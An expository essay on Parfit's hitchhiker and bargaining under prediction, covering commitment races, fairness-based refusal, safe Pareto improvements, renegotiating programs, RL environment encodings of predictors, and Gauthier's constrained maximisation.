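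He could instead plan to find out what the driver is doing and respond as well as he can. That plan avoids every failed bargain, but it makes his limit depend on what he learns about her, so a driver who foresees it will hold out and take 70. He can't fix this by learning everything first and choosing later which facts to act on. If that choice depends on what he has learned, she can exploit it, and if it doesn't, he has gained nothing by learning.

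The trade-off therefore remains even when both agents are updateless. If they have different priors, each can adopt the plan that looks best to it, and the ride may still not happen. Greater intelligence may not help either, since the other side may be growing more intelligent too.

Yudkowsky objects that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can respond to any fact in the way its earlier self would have wanted. This corrects the caricature of updateless agents as afraid to learn, but the difficulty remains, because the earlier self has to choose those responses while knowing little about the agents it will meet.

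He also thinks commitment races happen only between agents who respond foolishly to an apparent commitment. On his view, a hitchhiker who hears that the driver has committed to 80 should refuse often enough that the driver would have done better to ask for a fair price. A driver who can foresee this gains nothing by committing early.

That answer works well against drivers who choose their price with the hitchhiker's response in mind. But some drivers may have committed to 80 long before, because they expected most hitchhikers to give in, and they won't lower the price for one who refuses. A driver may also have resolved to resist limits she considers unfair, for the same reason the hitchhiker resists her price. Yudkowsky accepts that there is an underlying problem he doesn't know how to solve, but he still doubts that the agent who commits first should get nearly everything.

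Another suggestion is to be updateless about observations but to accept whatever one works out by calculation. The hitchhiker would still pay on seeing the town, and he would have no reason to stop reasoning about the driver. But he would give in once he worked out that she would hold out for a higher price. This policy is safest if nearly everyone adopts it.

Races may be less common in practice. Holding out is worthwhile only for someone who expects the other side to be flexible. If drivers expect more than 5/9 of hitchhikers to hold out, they do better by being flexible. People also bargain using inherited norms about fairness and bullying, which they didn't choose in the middle of a race. It is an open question how far such norms would protect agents that hadn't inherited them.

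### Refusing an unfair price some of the time

Yudkowsky's proposal can be made precise with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split $10 and a responder either accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. Suppose the responder considers $5 fair. The online entry *ultimatum game* explains why two simple policies fail. If the responder accepts any offer, a proposer who predicts this will offer very little. If the responder rejects everything below $5, two people whose ideas of fairness differ by a cent get nothing. The entry recommends accepting fair offers and rejecting lower ones with a probability that makes the proposer's average gain fall slightly as the offer gets worse.

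For the hitchhiker, let V = 100 and g = 10 again. An even split of the surplus puts the price at 55 and gives each side 45. If the driver asks for 80, she gains 70 when he accepts, so her average gain is below 45 if the probability that he accepts is below 45/70, or about 64%. For any price c above 55, this threshold is 45/(c − 10).

| Price asked | Accept less often than | Hitchhiker's average gain at that limit |
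|---|---|---|
| 60 | 90% | 36 |
| 70 | 75% | 22.5 |
| 80 | 64% | 12.9 |
| 90 | 56% | 5.6 |

Suppose the hitchhiker accepts a price of 80 with probability 60%. The driver then averages 42 by asking for 80 and 45 by asking for the fair price of 55, so a driver who knows his policy asks for 55 and he always gets a ride. If she is stubborn and asks for 80 anyway, he averages 12 instead of the 20 he would get by always accepting. A 40% chance of dying in the desert is a large risk to take to discourage drivers he will never meet, and a CDT hitchhiker would accept as soon as he heard the demand.

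The policy causes fewer bargains to fail when the disagreement is small. If the driver honestly believes that 60 is fair, a hitchhiker who accepts it 89% of the time loses the bargain only one time in nine. The driver then averages 44.5, so she still gains nothing by having a view of fairness that favours her.

The random draw has to take place after the driver has named her price and before the ride. If she could foresee the result, she would ask for 80 when he was going to accept it and 55 when he wasn't, for an average of 60. If he drew only on reaching town, he would lose nothing by refusing, and the driver would still take him, since his average payment of 48 covers her trip.

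The proposal develops a more general rule from Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, which is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would at the point you consider fair. In his example, two programs play four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. They earn 12 each if both always cooperate and 8 each if both always defect. One program offers only a deal worth 9 to its partner and 14 to itself. The partner should refuse, because others will offer nothing better to a program known to accept such deals. But if the other side sincerely believes that the fair result is 11 and 13, a compromise of 10 and 11 is acceptable. Both still do better than 8, but both do worse than 12, so the compromise doesn't reward anyone for adopting a skewed idea of fairness.

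*Cooperative Oracles* formalises this idea by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which the player doesn't feel exploited. The hitchhiker can produce outcomes that are worse for both players by refusing at random. If he accepts a price of 80 with probability 60%, the average gains are 12 for him and 42 for the driver, both below 45.

A reader of Yudkowsky's post proposed a less wasteful rule, under which each side gets what the other considers fair for it. If the driver thinks a price of 60 is fair and the hitchhiker thinks 55 is, the hitchhiker gains 40 and the driver gains 45, and only 5 of the surplus is wasted. Neither gains by exaggerating. But other readers noticed that each side's idea of fairness would then affect only what the other receives, so the driver could threaten to adopt a harsher one without reducing her own gain, whereas under Yudkowsky's rule adopting it would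 reduce her gain.

His rule still needs a starting idea of fairness, which he assumes. An even split of money is easy to calculate, but utilities have no natural common scale, so dividing a life and a taxi fare "equally" has no settled meaning. He also warns that the calculation must include the other side's costs and alternatives. If another stranded hitchhiker nearby would pay 80, losing this one costs the driver much less than 45, and a 60% chance of acceptance no longer deters her.

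### Improving a bargain without settling it

Two parties who can't agree on a price might still agree on what to do if bargaining fails. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is "safe" if this holds however the parties would otherwise have played. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements in 2022. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two countries that would go to war over a territory. Each could instead tell its negotiators to accept a lottery that awards the territory with the same probabilities as the war would have, without having to concede that it would have lost.

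*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies the same idea to choosing between games. Suppose someone can decide whether Alice and Bob play Chicken or receive $5 each. The better option for them may depend on how they would play Chicken. But sometimes one game's outcome is sure to be better than another's, even when nobody knows which equilibrium the players would reach.

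*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) builds such improvements out of "token games". The players first bind themselves to a rule that turns written words into real actions and payments, then play the original game on paper. The rule makes each player's new payoff mv + b, where v is the old payoff, m is positive, and m and b are the same for all outcomes. This leaves the player's incentives unchanged, so holding out is attractive in the new game exactly when it was in the original.

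In one of their examples, two players of Chicken get −9 each if both dare and 3 each if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The second player can also "concede", which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. Without an agreement, the second player never concedes, because swerving is always better for them, but conceding gives the two players a higher total than any ordinary outcome. By agreeing to use this action and share the proceeds, they can turn every payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5. If both dare, each then gets −2 instead of −9, and no outcome is worse for either player.

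The hitchhiker's bargain contains no such unused surplus. A ride creates 90 in total at any price, so the 70–20, 45–45 and 20–70 splits are all efficient, and a safe improvement must leave them unchanged. A formula of the form mv + b that leaves 20 and 70 unchanged also leaves 0 unchanged. Payments between the two parties therefore can't improve the outcome when both hold out without changing the incentives.

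Sauerberg and Oesterheld get round this by bringing in an outsider. Applied to the hitchhiker, their scheme works as follows:

1. The hitchhiker and the driver bind themselves to make the trip whatever happens.
2. They sell an outside bettor a contract that pays 90 if both write "hold out", and otherwise pays nothing. They split the proceeds.
3. Each writes "hold out" or "flexible", and payments reproduce the amounts in the table of payoffs.

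If both write "hold out", the hitchhiker gets home and pays 100, of which 10 covers the driver's trip and 90 goes to the bettor. Each party's gain from the ride is still zero, but nobody dies and both keep their share of the contract's price. At the equilibrium where each holds out with probability 5/9, the contract is worth about 27.8. Selling it raises each side's average from about 31 to 45.

This scheme requires a good deal of trust and several safeguards. The parties must make no other commitments before the sale, or they could raise the contract's price by promising to be stubborn. The bettor must be unable to influence them, and they must not learn what the bettor paid until afterwards, because the price might change their beliefs about each other. Most importantly, they must be able to bind themselves, which the hitchhiker in Parfit's story cannot do. A reliable forecast that he will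 keep such an agreement could replace that ability, but only if the driver can forecast his behaviour under the whole scheme.

The method also assumes that players treat two games alike if they differ only in their labels and the scale of each player's payoffs. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), which studies commitments that others can verify afterwards, makes this assumption explicit. The assumption is plausible for agents that maximise expected utility, but a frightened person might hold out more readily once being left in the desert no longer means death, even if the calculation is the same.

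To find out how often such improvements exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Token games with payments between the players yielded improvements much more often than earlier methods, and the gains were much larger. They also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to adopt, since payments can shift the gains from one side to the other.

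### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues address this second bargain in a setting where each side submits a program that can read the other's. Bargaining can still fail even though the programs can read each other. A hitchhiker might expect most drivers' programs to give way to any program that always holds out, and to exploit any other. He then does best to submit a program that always holds out. If the driver expects the same of hitchhikers' programs, he submits one too, and the hitchhiker gets no ride.

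A renegotiating program adds a second stage to an ordinary program, called its default. It first works out what the two sides' defaults would do against each other. If the result is wasteful and the other program also renegotiates, the two compare the alternatives they would accept, which must be at least as good for both sides as the default result. If they agree on one, they carry it out. Otherwise, they follow their defaults.

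In the paper's example, two AI assistants are choosing a meeting time for their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own principal's favourite, there is no meeting. Renegotiating programs can fall back on the third slot, which is better for both principals than not meeting.

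A program that can propose only one alternative may still fail to match the other program's proposal. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the set the other would announce. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. Under their assumptions, each player is willing to include enough outcomes to guarantee each side at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. For the meeting, that minimum is 1 each. Including these outcomes doesn't weaken a player's position, because the other side gets more than its minimum from them only if it would have anyway.

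How much this is worth to the hitchhiker depends on which prices are possible. If the only candidates are 30, 55 and 80, each side gets at least 20 from any ride, so the guarantee is 20 each. The programs could provide this by arranging a ride at 55 with probability 4/9. But if the price can be anything from 10 to 100, the efficient outcomes include a ride at 100, which leaves the hitchhiker with nothing, and a ride at 10, which leaves the driver with nothing. The guarantee is then zero for both, the same as with no ride. Renegotiation protects them only if they have some other way to rule out extreme prices.

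A guaranteed 20 could also make both sides more stubborn. It would replace the zeros in the payoff table for when both hold out, so holding out would be at least as good as flexibility whatever the other side did. If both always held out and got only the guaranteed 20, they would do worse than at the equilibrium without renegotiation, where they average about 31 each. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it compares each program with a renegotiating version of itself while taking the defaults as given. Token games avoid the problem by keeping the incentives the same.

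The assumptions about beliefs are just as important. Each player must be certain that the other won't punish a program for allowing renegotiation, or withdraw concessions because it accepts more outcomes. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that a counterpart would have no motive to do either. A driver who had committed early to punishing any sign of flexibility would be an exception, and the hitchhiker would need to rule out that possibility before showing her his program.

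## Writing the bargain as an environment for artificial agents

To present the hitchhiker's problem to a program, a designer has to specify what the program observes, what it can do and what rewards it receives. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error which actions bring reward, this specification is called an environment. Standard environments have no way to represent the driver's prediction. Researchers have proposed several ways to add it, and whether the agent should pay can depend on which one the designer picks.

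### A forecast with nowhere to come from

The standard environment is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the chance of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. A policy maps each state to an action, and solving the process means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward. Miles (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents*, stresses that the policy is not part of the process. The process can respond to a policy only through the actions it produces.

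Suppose a designer writes the bargain as an environment with two states, "stranded" and "in town", using the figures from Miles's version (V = 1,000,000, c = 20, g = 10 and a driver who is right 98% of the time). The process moves from the first state to the second with probability q, and otherwise ends with no reward. In town, paying earns 999,980 and refusing earns 1,000,000. Since q is part of the transition function, it is the same for every policy, so refusing is better by 20 whenever the hitchhiker reaches town.

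The designer might watch some paying hitchhikers, see that 98% of them get rides, and set q to 0.98. The best policy in this process is to refuse, with an expected reward of 980,000. But a hitchhiker who followed that policy in the desert would average 20,000, because the driver would usually predict that he would refuse.

A partially observable process hides the state and gives the agent observations instead. The designer could make the driver's opinion of the hitchhiker part of this hidden state, but the opinion would still have to come from a fixed probability or from something the hitchhiker had already done.

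### Agents that other agents can read

In a master's thesis at the University of Kentucky, Miles remedies this by putting the agents inside the process. An agent consists of a brain, a set of actions and a set of sensors. The brain is a function that takes the latest reward, the sensors' reports and the available actions, and returns an action and the agent's brain for the next step. A sensor is a function of the state, all the rewards and all the agents, so one agent's sensor can examine another agent's brain.

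At each tick of a shared clock, every sensor produces an observation, and every brain returns an action and the brain that will replace it at the next tick. The transition function then produces the next state and the next list of agents, and it can add, remove or change agents. Because the system includes every policy, it runs as a closed Markov chain.

Miles was mostly interested in environments that alter the agents in them. In one of his test cases, an agent that walks over a square of whisky acts at random most of the time from then on. In another, which is closer to the driver's forecast, several predators hunt together while some secretly work against the rest, and each has a sensor that shows how another predator would value the sensor owner's situation. Miles admits that identifying the saboteurs brings no extra reward in that task, but a sensor does benefit the driver. If half of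 all hitchhikers would pay, a driver with no sensor breaks even by giving everyone a ride, while a driver with a 98% sensor nets 4.8 per hitchhiker.

### The hitchhiker and the 98% sensor

Miles's version of the hitchhiker's problem has one state, in which the hitchhiker and driver meet in the desert. The hitchhiker can pay or refuse, and the driver can drive to the city or leave. Only the driver has a sensor, which reports whether the hitchhiker will pay and is right with probability 0.98. Both act at the same moment, and then the process ends. The table gives the rewards Miles assigns, with the hitchhiker's first.

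| | Driver leaves | Driver gives a ride |
|---|---|---|
| **Hitchhiker pays** | 0, 0 | 999,980, 20 |
| **Hitchhiker refuses** | 0, 0 | 1,000,000, −10 |

The driver's brain is a fixed rule: drive if the sensor reports "will pay", and leave otherwise. A hitchhiker whose brain returns "pay" therefore has an expected payoff of 0.98 × 999,980, or about 979,980, while one whose brain returns "refuse" has an expected payoff of 0.02 × 1,000,000, or 20,000.

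Miles thinks the correct policy, paying, is nearly obvious once the problem is written in this form. He also notes that, according to the table alone, refusing never leaves the hitchhiker worse off and sometimes leaves him 20 better off. A CDT hitchhiker would refuse for that reason. Paying looks obvious only to someone who compares whole brains, each together with the forecast it would lead to, and philosophers disagree about whether to compare them that way.

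Nobody ran this case, because the learning algorithms in the thesis need many trials and the bargain happens only once. Running it would have exposed an error in the driver's code. The code compares the sensor's report with the name of the hitchhiker's action instead of with "will pay", so as written, the driver leaves every hitchhiker in the desert.

If the driver and the hitchhiker act simultaneously, the payoffs stay the same, but the hitchhiker chooses without knowing whether he has a ride. Miles says this version loses no information, yet it changes what an EDT hitchhiker does. His problem becomes the ordinary Newcomb problem with a closed box, so he pays, although he would refuse if he could see the town.

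A designer could restore the original order by adding a second state for the town, a sensor that tells the hitchhiker where he is, and a sensor for the driver that runs the hitchhiker's brain on the report "in town". The driver's job would then be harder, because brains change at every step and she would have to forecast the one he will have on arrival.

### A driver who chooses her own rule

The reward table also leaves out the driver's fuel on the paid trip. She spends 10 on fuel whether or not the hitchhiker pays her 20, so a ride with payment should be worth 10 to her. The omission doesn't affect the hitchhiker's calculations or a driver who follows a fixed rule, but it does affect a driver who decides for herself whether to trust her sensor.

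Let x be the share of hitchhikers who would pay. A "will pay" report comes from a payer with probability 0.98x and from a misread refuser with probability 0.02(1 − x). The driver gains as much from a paid ride as she loses from an unpaid one, so she should drive when the first probability is larger, which is when x is above 2%. With Miles's uncorrected 20, she would drive when x is above about 1%. So the fixed rule is reasonable even when almost all hitchhikers are cheats. If x is below 2%, most "will pay" reports are mistakes, and she should leave everyone behind.

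The rule also fails when more than 98% of hitchhikers would pay. Most of those reported as refusers are then payers whom the sensor has misread, so the driver does better to ignore it and take everyone. But then refusers get rides too. If hitchhikers choose their brains in advance and the driver responds as well as she can, there is an equilibrium in which 98% of them pay. She takes everyone reported as a payer and turns away about one in 48,000 of those reported as refusers. This resembles the equilibrium for a driver who has to buy her forecasts, except that here the forecast is free and refusers persist because it is imperfect.

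### Can a partially observable process express the case?

Miles argues that a partially observable process could not plausibly model the bargain, because the agents are not part of the process and it would have no source for the driver's judgement. A designer could add a contract that forces the hitchhiker to pay once he has signed it, but Miles thinks this loses the core of the dilemma.

Research on Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it, suggests another way. Let the hitchhiker be the leader and the driver the follower. Gerstgrasser and Parkes (2022), in *Oracles & Followers*, consider followers who learn about the leader's policy only through queries, which means presenting it with an observation and seeing what action it returns. They prove that for any such follower, it is possible to construct the leader's problem as a partially observable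 process. For the hitchhiker, the process could run like this:

1. It shows him "in town" and records whether he pays. This choice earns and costs him nothing.
2. It reverses the record with probability 2%.
3. If the record now reads "pays", it shows him "in town" again, and this time his choice determines the rewards. Otherwise it ends with nothing for him.

The record is a hidden part of the state, and each step depends only on the state and the latest action. A hitchhiker who always pays in town averages 979,980 and one who always refuses averages 20,000, as in Miles's version.

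But a hitchhiker who remembers the first question can pay the first time and refuse the second, for an average of 980,000, about 20 more than an honest payer gets. This is the best policy in the process as it stands. In *Stackelberg POMDP*, Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2022) therefore consider only policies that depend on the history of the game, here the desert and the ride, and keep no memory of the queries. They prove that the best such policy is also the leader's best commitment.

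So Miles's claim is true of partially observable processes as people usually solve them, with policies that can use everything the agent has seen. It is too strong as a claim about what such a process can express. But the exception depends largely on restricting the agent's memory, and that restriction comes from which solutions we permit, not from the process itself.

The theorem also does not cover followers who read the leader's policy directly, for instance from the weights of a neural network. Miles's sensors can do this. This gap may not matter much for the hitchhiker, because a driver who reads his code to find out what he will do in town could learn the same thing by asking. It would matter if the driver rejected him over something in the code that never affects his behaviour.

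In return for the restriction on memory, the driver no longer has to follow a fixed rule. She can use any procedure that works through queries, including a learning algorithm that tries out many rides before settling on a response.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues show that a learning step can push the leader's policy in the wrong direction if it accounts only for the game itself and ignores the effect on the follower's response. The same can happen when training a hitchhiker. Suppose he pays half the time. Becoming one percentage point more likely to pay costs him 0.1 on average in town but gains him about 9,600 through the driver's forecast. A learner that counts only what happens after the ride includes the loss but not the gain, so it learns to refuse to pay.

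### Environments that run the agent

The driver can also question the hitchhiker without his seeing it. An ordinary environment responds only to what has happened so far. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) define an extended environment as one that also takes the agent itself as an input, so it can run the agent on situations that have not arisen. They point out that rewinding an ordinary environment would not have the same effect because the agent would remember the first attempt, which is also the difficulty with the three-step process above.

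They don't discuss the hitchhiker, but his problem is easy to write in their form:

```
environment(hitchhiker):
    forecast = hitchhiker("stranded", "picked up", "in town")
    with probability 0.02: reverse forecast
    if forecast = PAY: give the real hitchhiker a ride
    otherwise: leave him in the desert
```

The forecast comes from a hidden run, so the real hitchhiker can keep all his memories. The driver is part of the environment and follows whatever rule the designer gave her. Newcomblike decision processes, in which the dynamics depend directly on the agent's policy, are a narrower version of the same idea. Alexander and colleagues say that taking one box is the clear solution to Newcomb's problem in either form, because they score an agent by the total reward it collects from the start, which includes the effects of the environment's response to the hidden run.

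In one of their examples, Tempting Button, the agent faces a temptation much like the hitchhiker's at the cash machine. The agent passes through a series of rooms, a quarter of which contain a button. If there is a button, the agent gains 1 for pushing it and loses 1 for leaving it alone. If there isn't, the agent's actual action makes no difference. The environment runs the agent on the same history with a button in the room, and the agent loses 1 if it would have pushed the button and gains 1 if it wouldn't have. Like refusing to pay, pushing a button always gives a better immediate result and has no later consequences. But an agent that always pushes averages −0.5 per room, while one that never pushes averages +0.5.

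Four standard learning algorithms did badly over 100,000 steps. Q-learning averaged −0.45, DQN −0.47, A2C −0.50 and PPO −0.24. They were built for ordinary environments, and nothing in their observations connected the losses in empty rooms with their actions in the other rooms. The result is weak evidence about agents that can reason about being predicted, since none of these could.

The authors' software lets the environment create fresh copies of the agent and train them on any history it chooses. A driver built this way would train a second hitchhiker from scratch on the first one's experiences, with an arrival in town added at the end. This works only if two copies with identical training always act identically. The authors suggest that agents that need random numbers could draw them from a shared list made in advance. The driver could then predict even a hitchhiker who decided by coin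 toss, because the copy would get the same result.

Alexander and colleagues define a "reality check", which lets an agent detect a false history by first asking whether it would really have taken the actions in it. If not, the agent ignores everything else and repeats its first action. In ordinary environments the change has no effect, since the agent never meets a false history. In two extended versions of a pole-balancing task, it significantly improved the scores of DQN and PPO, because their hypothetical behaviour became simple enough to learn from. A reality check could also mislead the driver. If her simulation includes a remark that the hitchhiker would never have made on the journey, a hitchhiker with a reality check may act quite differently in the simulation from how he will act in town.

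### Forecasts that depend on a rule

Miles and Alexander provide environments to run, while *mechanised causal graphs* are a tool for reasoning about the bargain on paper and stating exactly where the decision theories differ. In a causal graph, arrows lead from causes to their effects. To find out what an act would cause, one sets its value directly and removes the arrows leading into it, an operation written "do". *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) gives every variable a second node, its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule.

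They apply this to the transparent Newcomb problem, and the translation to the hitchhiker is direct. One arrow runs from his rule to his payment. Another path runs from his rule, through the driver's way of forecasting, to the ride. A further arrow runs from the ride to the payment, since he sees the town before choosing. His reward U depends on the ride and the payment. Writing D for the payment, the theories calculate:

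- CDT: E[U | do(D), ride], which is 999,980 for paying and 1,000,000 for refusing.
- EDT: E[U | D, ride], which gives the same two figures.
- FDT: E[U | do(rule)], which is 979,980 for a rule of paying and 20,000 for a rule of refusing.

Unlike CDT's formula, FDT's ranks rules instead of acts and does not condition on the observed ride. MacDermott and colleagues call this combination "updatelessness" and show that it can be added to evidential, causal or functional decision theory. They compare all three theories with and without it. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the three updateless versions recommend leaving the $1,000, and the other three recommend taking it. In the hitchhiker's case, the updateless versions likewise recommend paying the driver, and the others recommend not paying.

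The hitchhiker's rule is an ordinary cause of the forecast, so an updateless version of CDT, which uses only physical causes, also pays. Justifying the payment therefore doesn't require the logical link that FDT draws between copies of a decision function. That link makes a difference when two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma. FDT cooperates while updateless CDT defects, because neither agent's rule physically causes the other's.

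The theories also differ in how an agent could learn the numbers it needs. An EDT hitchhiker could watch other hitchhikers and note what happened to those who paid. For updateless CDT, an experimenter could randomly assign travellers a rule of paying or refusing, send them into the desert and compare their rewards. MacDermott and colleagues know of no such procedure for FDT, even in principle, because nobody has formally described how to measure the effects of a logical change. They suggest that updateless EDT, which needs only observation, is probably an adequate substitute.

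The graphs also show why the forecast should depend on the rule. If it depended on the payment, the payment would affect the ride while the ride affected the payment, and the graph would contain a loop. An agent that saw the prediction could then do the opposite, making a supposedly accurate predictor wrong every time. A forecast of what the agent would do on seeing the town does not create this loop.

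### When the hitchhiker predicts the driver too

The driver is the predictor in all these encodings. For each one, the table shows whether the hitchhiker could also predict and what he should do if the encoding is taken literally.

| Encoding | Where the forecast comes from | Can he predict her? | Favoured choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision process | A fixed probability | Only as a fixed part of the world | Refuse |
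| Process with a hidden query | His own earlier answer | He commits first and she responds | Pay, if he can't remember the query |
| Miles's embedded agents | A sensor that reads his brain | Yes, with a sensor of his own | Pay, if whole brains are compared |
| Extended environment | A hidden run of his program | The definition gives him no access to her code | Pay |
| Mechanised causal graph | An arrow from his rule | There is only one decision | Pay under updateless theories |

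Except in the ordinary process, the verdicts come from scoring complete policies from the start. This scoring compares all stranded hitchhikers, and CDT's defenders reject that comparison as a test of what to do in town. Writing the problem as an environment makes the assumption behind the scoring precise but gives them no new reason to accept it.

Only Miles's framework lets the hitchhiker read the driver in return, but it also allows sensors whose definitions don't determine their outputs or can't be satisfied. Miles gives the example of two agents with one sensor each, where each sensor returns the other's output. The definitions hold if both return "yes" and also if both return "no". If one sensor instead returned the opposite of the other's output, no pair of outputs would be consistent.

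A hitchhiker who senses whether the driver will stop, and a driver who senses whether the hitchhiker will pay, can end up in the same position. This is the regress of two programs that run each other, but it occurs in the definition of the world instead of the agents' code. Miles doesn't want to ban such sensors, since physics already allows people to think about each other's thinking, as they do in rock, paper, scissors. He proposes limiting the computation available to brains and sensors, and cites the work on bounded programs that prove things about each other. The thesis leaves this for future work.

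Miles suggests that the hitchhiker could have a sensor for the driver's accuracy and pay only if that accuracy is above the threshold, which is about 50.0005% with these sums. This milder kind of mutual reading isn't circular, because her accuracy is fixed and doesn't depend on him.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, put the predictions in the agents' beliefs instead. Their agents consider a range of possible "universes", each of which describes the agent's own behaviour and everything around it, including other agents. An agent updates its beliefs on what it observes and on its own actions, so its action can be evidence about another agent that may think as it does. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, where each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, such an agent expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates.

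Both sides can predict each other here, as long as each gives some probability to the universe they are actually in. This condition, called a "grain of truth", is hard to meet. The hitchhiker's best policy depends on which drivers he considers possible, and the driver may not have considered that policy. If she adds it to those she considers, her own best policy may change to one he has not considered, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this cycle by constructing classes of universes that already contain the agents reasoning about them. Under the grain of truth condition, each agent's predictions of itself and of the others converge on the truth as its history grows, though a single meeting in the desert provides only a short history. The agents are idealised, with a prior over all computable universes, and are meant as a standard for real systems to approach.

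They base the agents' choices on a form of EDT in which an agent asks what to expect given its history and each possible next action. They set aside FDT and a version of EDT that evaluates whole policies, judging both hard to formalise in this setting and further from how current foundation models work. They do not discuss the hitchhiker, but an agent of this kind in his position would refuse to pay on reaching town, like any other EDT hitchhiker, because the ride is already part of his history. A driver who has learned to predict him would therefore leave him in the desert.

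Neither reason that can lead an EDT hitchhiker to pay in town applies to these agents. They must give every action a nonzero probability, or their expectations would be undefined, so they consider refusing even when the driver predicts perfectly. They also maximise only their own reward, so an agent that suspected it was the driver's simulation of the hitchhiker would gain nothing by rescuing the real one.

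In Miles's simultaneous version, the same agent would pay, because he chooses before he knows whether he will get the ride. Whether agents of this kind get home therefore depends on a simplification that was supposed to lose no information.

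## Experiments with simulated populations and learning agents

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier gives an inequality for how readable honest people must be to profit, which a simulation can test. He compares two dispositions among people who play the prisoner's dilemma once with each stranger they meet. A *straightforward maximiser* always does whatever is best for him, given what the other will do. A *constrained maximiser* keeps her side of a fair joint plan if she expects the other to keep his, and otherwise acts like a straightforward maximiser.

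### Gauthier's condition

Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, sets out Gauthier's argument. If people were opaque, straightforward maximisers would do better because they could exploit every constrained maximiser they met. If people were transparent, constrained maximisers would recognise straightforward maximisers and refuse to deal with them, but would still cooperate with each other. Gauthier thinks real people are *translucent*, meaning that others can read their dispositions better than by guessing, but not with certainty. Which disposition does better then depends on numbers such as how often people read each other correctly.

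Let exploiting a cooperator be worth 1, a deal that both sides keep u, no deal n, and being exploited 0, with 1 > u > n > 0. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let m be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and e the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools one of them. The expected payoffs are then

constrained: n + rm(u − n) − (1 − r)en

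straightforward: n + re(1 − n)

and the constrained maximiser does better when

m/e > (1 − n)/(u − n) + (1 − r)n / [r(u − n)].

The first term on the right compares the gain from cheating with the gain from cooperating. The second is the loss from being cheated, which grows as constrained maximisers become rarer. If n is 1/3 and u is 2/3, the right-hand side is 2 + (1 − r)/r. Recognition must then be three times as likely as being fooled when half the population is constrained, and eleven times as likely when a tenth is.

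The hitchhiker needs much less than this. He pays after he has had the ride, so nobody can exploit him for being willing to pay, and the second term disappears. If the driver picks up a share a of payers and a share b of refusers, paying is the better policy when a/b > V/(V − c), which is about 1.001 with the usual sums. (Setting a = p and b = 1 − p gives the accuracy threshold from the philosophical debate.)

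*Translucent Players* (2014) models translucency as a belief. A player who intends to cooperate believes that if she switched to defecting, the other player would detect it with probability α and could change his action in response. A hitchhiker who believes this about the driver sticks to his plan to pay if α is above c/V, or 0.1%. But he loses this reason once he gets the ride, because the driver can no longer respond to a switch.

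### How well people read strangers

In a 1993 experiment, the economist Robert Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested how well people could predict strangers' behavior. Groups of three talked for up to half an hour. Each person then privately played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma for money with each of the other two and predicted their choices. About 26% of all choices were defections. Players defected 57% of the time when their partner expected them to defect, compared with 19% of the time when their partner expected them to cooperate.

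These figures imply that cooperators were judged cooperative about 89% of the time and defectors were judged cooperative about 60% of the time. A driver with the same skill would pick up payers about one and a half times as often as refusers. Paying would then be the better policy at any price up to about a third of V.

The same skill would not be enough for Gauthier's constrained maximisers in the example above. Two of them would recognise each other about 79% of the time, and a straightforward maximiser would fool one about 60% of the time. The ratio of these rates is 1.3, but the condition requires at least 2 even if nearly everyone is constrained. So ordinary judgement of character might be enough for the hitchhiker's bargain but not for cooperation in a typical prisoner's dilemma.

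The experiment is weaker evidence about perfectly selfish hitchhikers. Nearly three-quarters of its players cooperated when nobody could punish them for defecting, and their partners may have been detecting guilt or goodwill, which the hitchhiker in the thought experiment lacks.

### Programs that test one another

In *Artificial Morality*, Danielson (1992) ran tournaments in which programs he called robots played games such as the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. The moral robots did better than their amoral competitors. According to *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* (Philipps, 1994), Danielson wrote the robots in Prolog so that they could recognise each other's strategies before a single encounter. They were therefore transparent, which is the easiest case for Gauthier's argument.

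Danielson also thought Gauthier's reasoning had a gap. A constrained maximiser cooperates with anyone who will cooperate, including people who would cooperate whatever she did, even though she could exploit them without losing their cooperation. Danielson's "reciprocal cooperator" therefore cooperates only with players whose cooperation depends on its own, much like PrudentBot two decades later.

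Gauthier called the reciprocal cooperator a "moral monster". Danielson replied that straightforward maximisers live off unconditional cooperators, so anyone who treats unconditional cooperators kindly indirectly helps the maximisers. He argued that both groups die out in a society of reciprocal cooperators. Philipps compares this to a farmer killing the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes, and thinks that no state could adopt it as a moral principle. He also doubts that exploiting the generous is always more rational, because a society in which people must bargain for every fair deal wastes time.

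A further problem arises when two reciprocal cooperators meet. Philipps sorts rules by level. At level zero, a player cooperates or defects unconditionally. At level one, a player responds to the act they expect from the other player, and at level two, to the other player's level-one rule. There are two rules at level zero, four at level one, 16 at level two and 65,536 at level three. Gauthier's rule is at level one and Danielson's is at level two.

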